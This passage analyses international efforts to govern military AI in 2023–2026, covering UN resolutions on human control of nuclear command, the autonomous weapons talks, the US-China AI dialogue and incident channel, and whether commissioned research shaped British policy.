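The REAIM summits have lost the support of the two states that matter most to competition in military AI, first China and then the United States. The first version of the Political Declaration asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed later in 2023 left this out.

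Mexico led the resolution on nuclear command, according to OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026). Britain, France and the United States voted against it, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution goes further than that promise. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that it demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The three governments may have objected to the wider scope or to the link with abolition, so their votes do not show that they want machines to launch missiles.

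In the other resolution, on military AI in general, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva for governments to discuss opportunities, risks, proposed norms and next steps. That mandate is much weaker than one to negotiate an agreement.

The United States has objected to the UN as a forum as well as to the texts. In February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on AI, which does not deal specifically with military uses. An American diplomat said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP, 2026). At the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October, the United States repeated that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military AI, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Supporters of international rules plan to meet next at a REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

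### The autonomous weapons talks

The longest-running talks are about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal.

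A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

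After negotiating through the night, the members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted in October for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both reactions are reasonable, because the members had agreed to write a text after more than ten years of discussions, but the three main opponents had kept their veto.

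InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. Governments negotiated that way to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might protect civilians in many wars, but it would do little to limit competition among those three countries. It also would not cover software that recommends targets for an officer to approve.

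### Washington and Beijing

China and the United States agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI and met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government can follow that principle and still use AI in early warning, so the Los Angeles Times is too broad in describing it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

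The dialogue then lapsed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the lapse remarkable given how fast AI was advancing. In May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, the two governments agreed to restart the dialogue. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed this, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

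LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports that in September American officials proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that week the White House announced a regular dialogue and a separate channel for incidents. It did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In a speech before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

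Bessent announced the understanding on human control in a television interview on 20 November, the day after the leaders met. He worded it in several ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved. Taken literally, the first version would rule out the automatic missile defences that ships use as a last resort, while the other two would probably allow them. All three would allow the hypothetical headquarters where an officer has eighteen seconds to approve each target, even though it could frighten an opponent into firing early.

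No written statement from the summit includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That remark is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

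Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the first meeting among Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, had suggested after the September summit that such limited results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. He still thought that talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

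### Priorities outside the major powers

A channel between Washington and Beijing may do little for a government mainly worried about armed groups with cheap drones. In 2025, UNIDIR facilitated five regional consultations on military AI, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports that consistent concerns in these meetings included the spread of AI to non-state armed groups, supply chain security and escalation involving nuclear-armed states. The Latin American and Caribbean meeting also covered policing, borders and organised crime.

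Participants stressed that countries differ widely in expertise, data and infrastructure. These gaps affect what a rule can achieve. For example, a government that promised to use only reliable AI might have nobody who could test an imported targeting system, so it would have to rely on the seller's assurances. Participants wanted practical guidance on buying and using AI, and closer work with the companies that design it. Afina sees this interest in working with companies as a change from 2024, when states recognised that industry mattered but did not yet treat it as decisive.

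Many states also preferred to hold talks between governments at the UN rather than in separate initiatives. An obvious reason is that every state has a vote in the General Assembly, while most have no part in a meeting between Trump and Xi. UNIDIR has its own stake in this preference, but the large majorities in the Assembly also suggest that states hold it. Small states can pass a resolution there without the major powers' support but cannot make those powers show restraint.

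### Did the research change policy?

Britain is a good test of whether research changes policy because its government commissioned research specifically to inform its diplomacy. Strong evidence of a study's influence would be an official document that credits it with a decision, or policy drafts from before and after the study. A later policy that merely resembles a study's recommendation is much weaker evidence, particularly if the government was likely to adopt the policy anyway.

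Suppose an observer initially thinks there is an even chance that a study influenced a ministry. If the ministry would adopt a common measure 80 per cent of the time without that influence and 95 per cent of the time with it, seeing the measure adopted raises the chance of influence only to 54 per cent. If the ministry would adopt an unusual measure 5 per cent of the time without the influence and 50 per cent with it, seeing that measure adopted raises the chance to 91 per cent.

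Most of the British evidence is weak because the government already favoured faster adoption and a leading role in shaping global rules before the study began. By then, Britain had also hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and endorsed the Political Declaration. Its support for the REAIM declaration in 2026 continued this policy. Britain also voted against the General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command. The simpler explanation for this vote is a nuclear policy shared with France and the United States, which voted the same way without having commissioned the study. The study's recommendation to work in small groups on nuclear risks could also explain it.

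The clearest documented result is further research. The foreign ministry later commissioned RAND to study attacks on AI systems. This fits the ministries' original plan for more detailed work, but RAND's summary does not describe the new study as a sequel or say that the first one changed policy. The new study advises governments to raise such attacks in international forums and build expertise across foreign policy, defence and cyber security. Its advice on channels of communication with adversaries resembles the confidence-building advice of 2024. The government may not have fully followed the earlier advice, or the same advice may just apply to the new subject too.

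RAND published its 2026 advice on communication channels four days after the White House announced the incident channel with China, so the advice cannot have contributed to that decision unless officials saw it before publication.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos, a new Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, had prompted Washington and Beijing to consider reviving their talks. During the transition, the Biden administration had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, but according to Sullivan the team showed little interest. The proposal for an emergency channel already existed, so research and earlier diplomacy may have determined what the governments turned to once they were alarmed. This is plausible, but historians would need the officials' papers to confirm it.

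### Should AI researchers lead arms control?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that AI researchers should build the tools states would need to check compliance with an agreement. Scientists did similar work in 1958, when experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. They were fairly confident about detecting tests in the atmosphere, but small underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes, and governments argued for years about inspections. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The research helped determine what governments could ban, but it did not lead them to accept inspectors.

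States sometimes accept limits they cannot verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought them of little military use. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly built a huge programme, which Russia's President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments may therefore sign an unverifiable agreement when they don't much want the weapon, but the agreement will not protect them from a state that does want it.

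This helps explain what governments have accepted so far. Few leaders want a machine to take the decision to launch nuclear weapons away from them, so they give up little by promising not to let one do so. They do want faster targeting and intelligence analysis, and no major power has offered to limit these. Researchers could make such limits easier to check, for example by finding a way to prove which version of a program a weapon is running without revealing how the program works. Even then, a government that considers the software essential would have little reason to sign an agreement limiting it.

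Researchers could also develop specific scenarios showing how AI errors could start, widen or prolong a war, which Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA are still lacking. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. American and Chinese researchers could do some of this work together and give both governments the same results. If they used fictional forces and publicly available models, neither military would have to reveal its software. Diplomats could begin with rules for drones at sea, because a navy can check compliance with its own radar.
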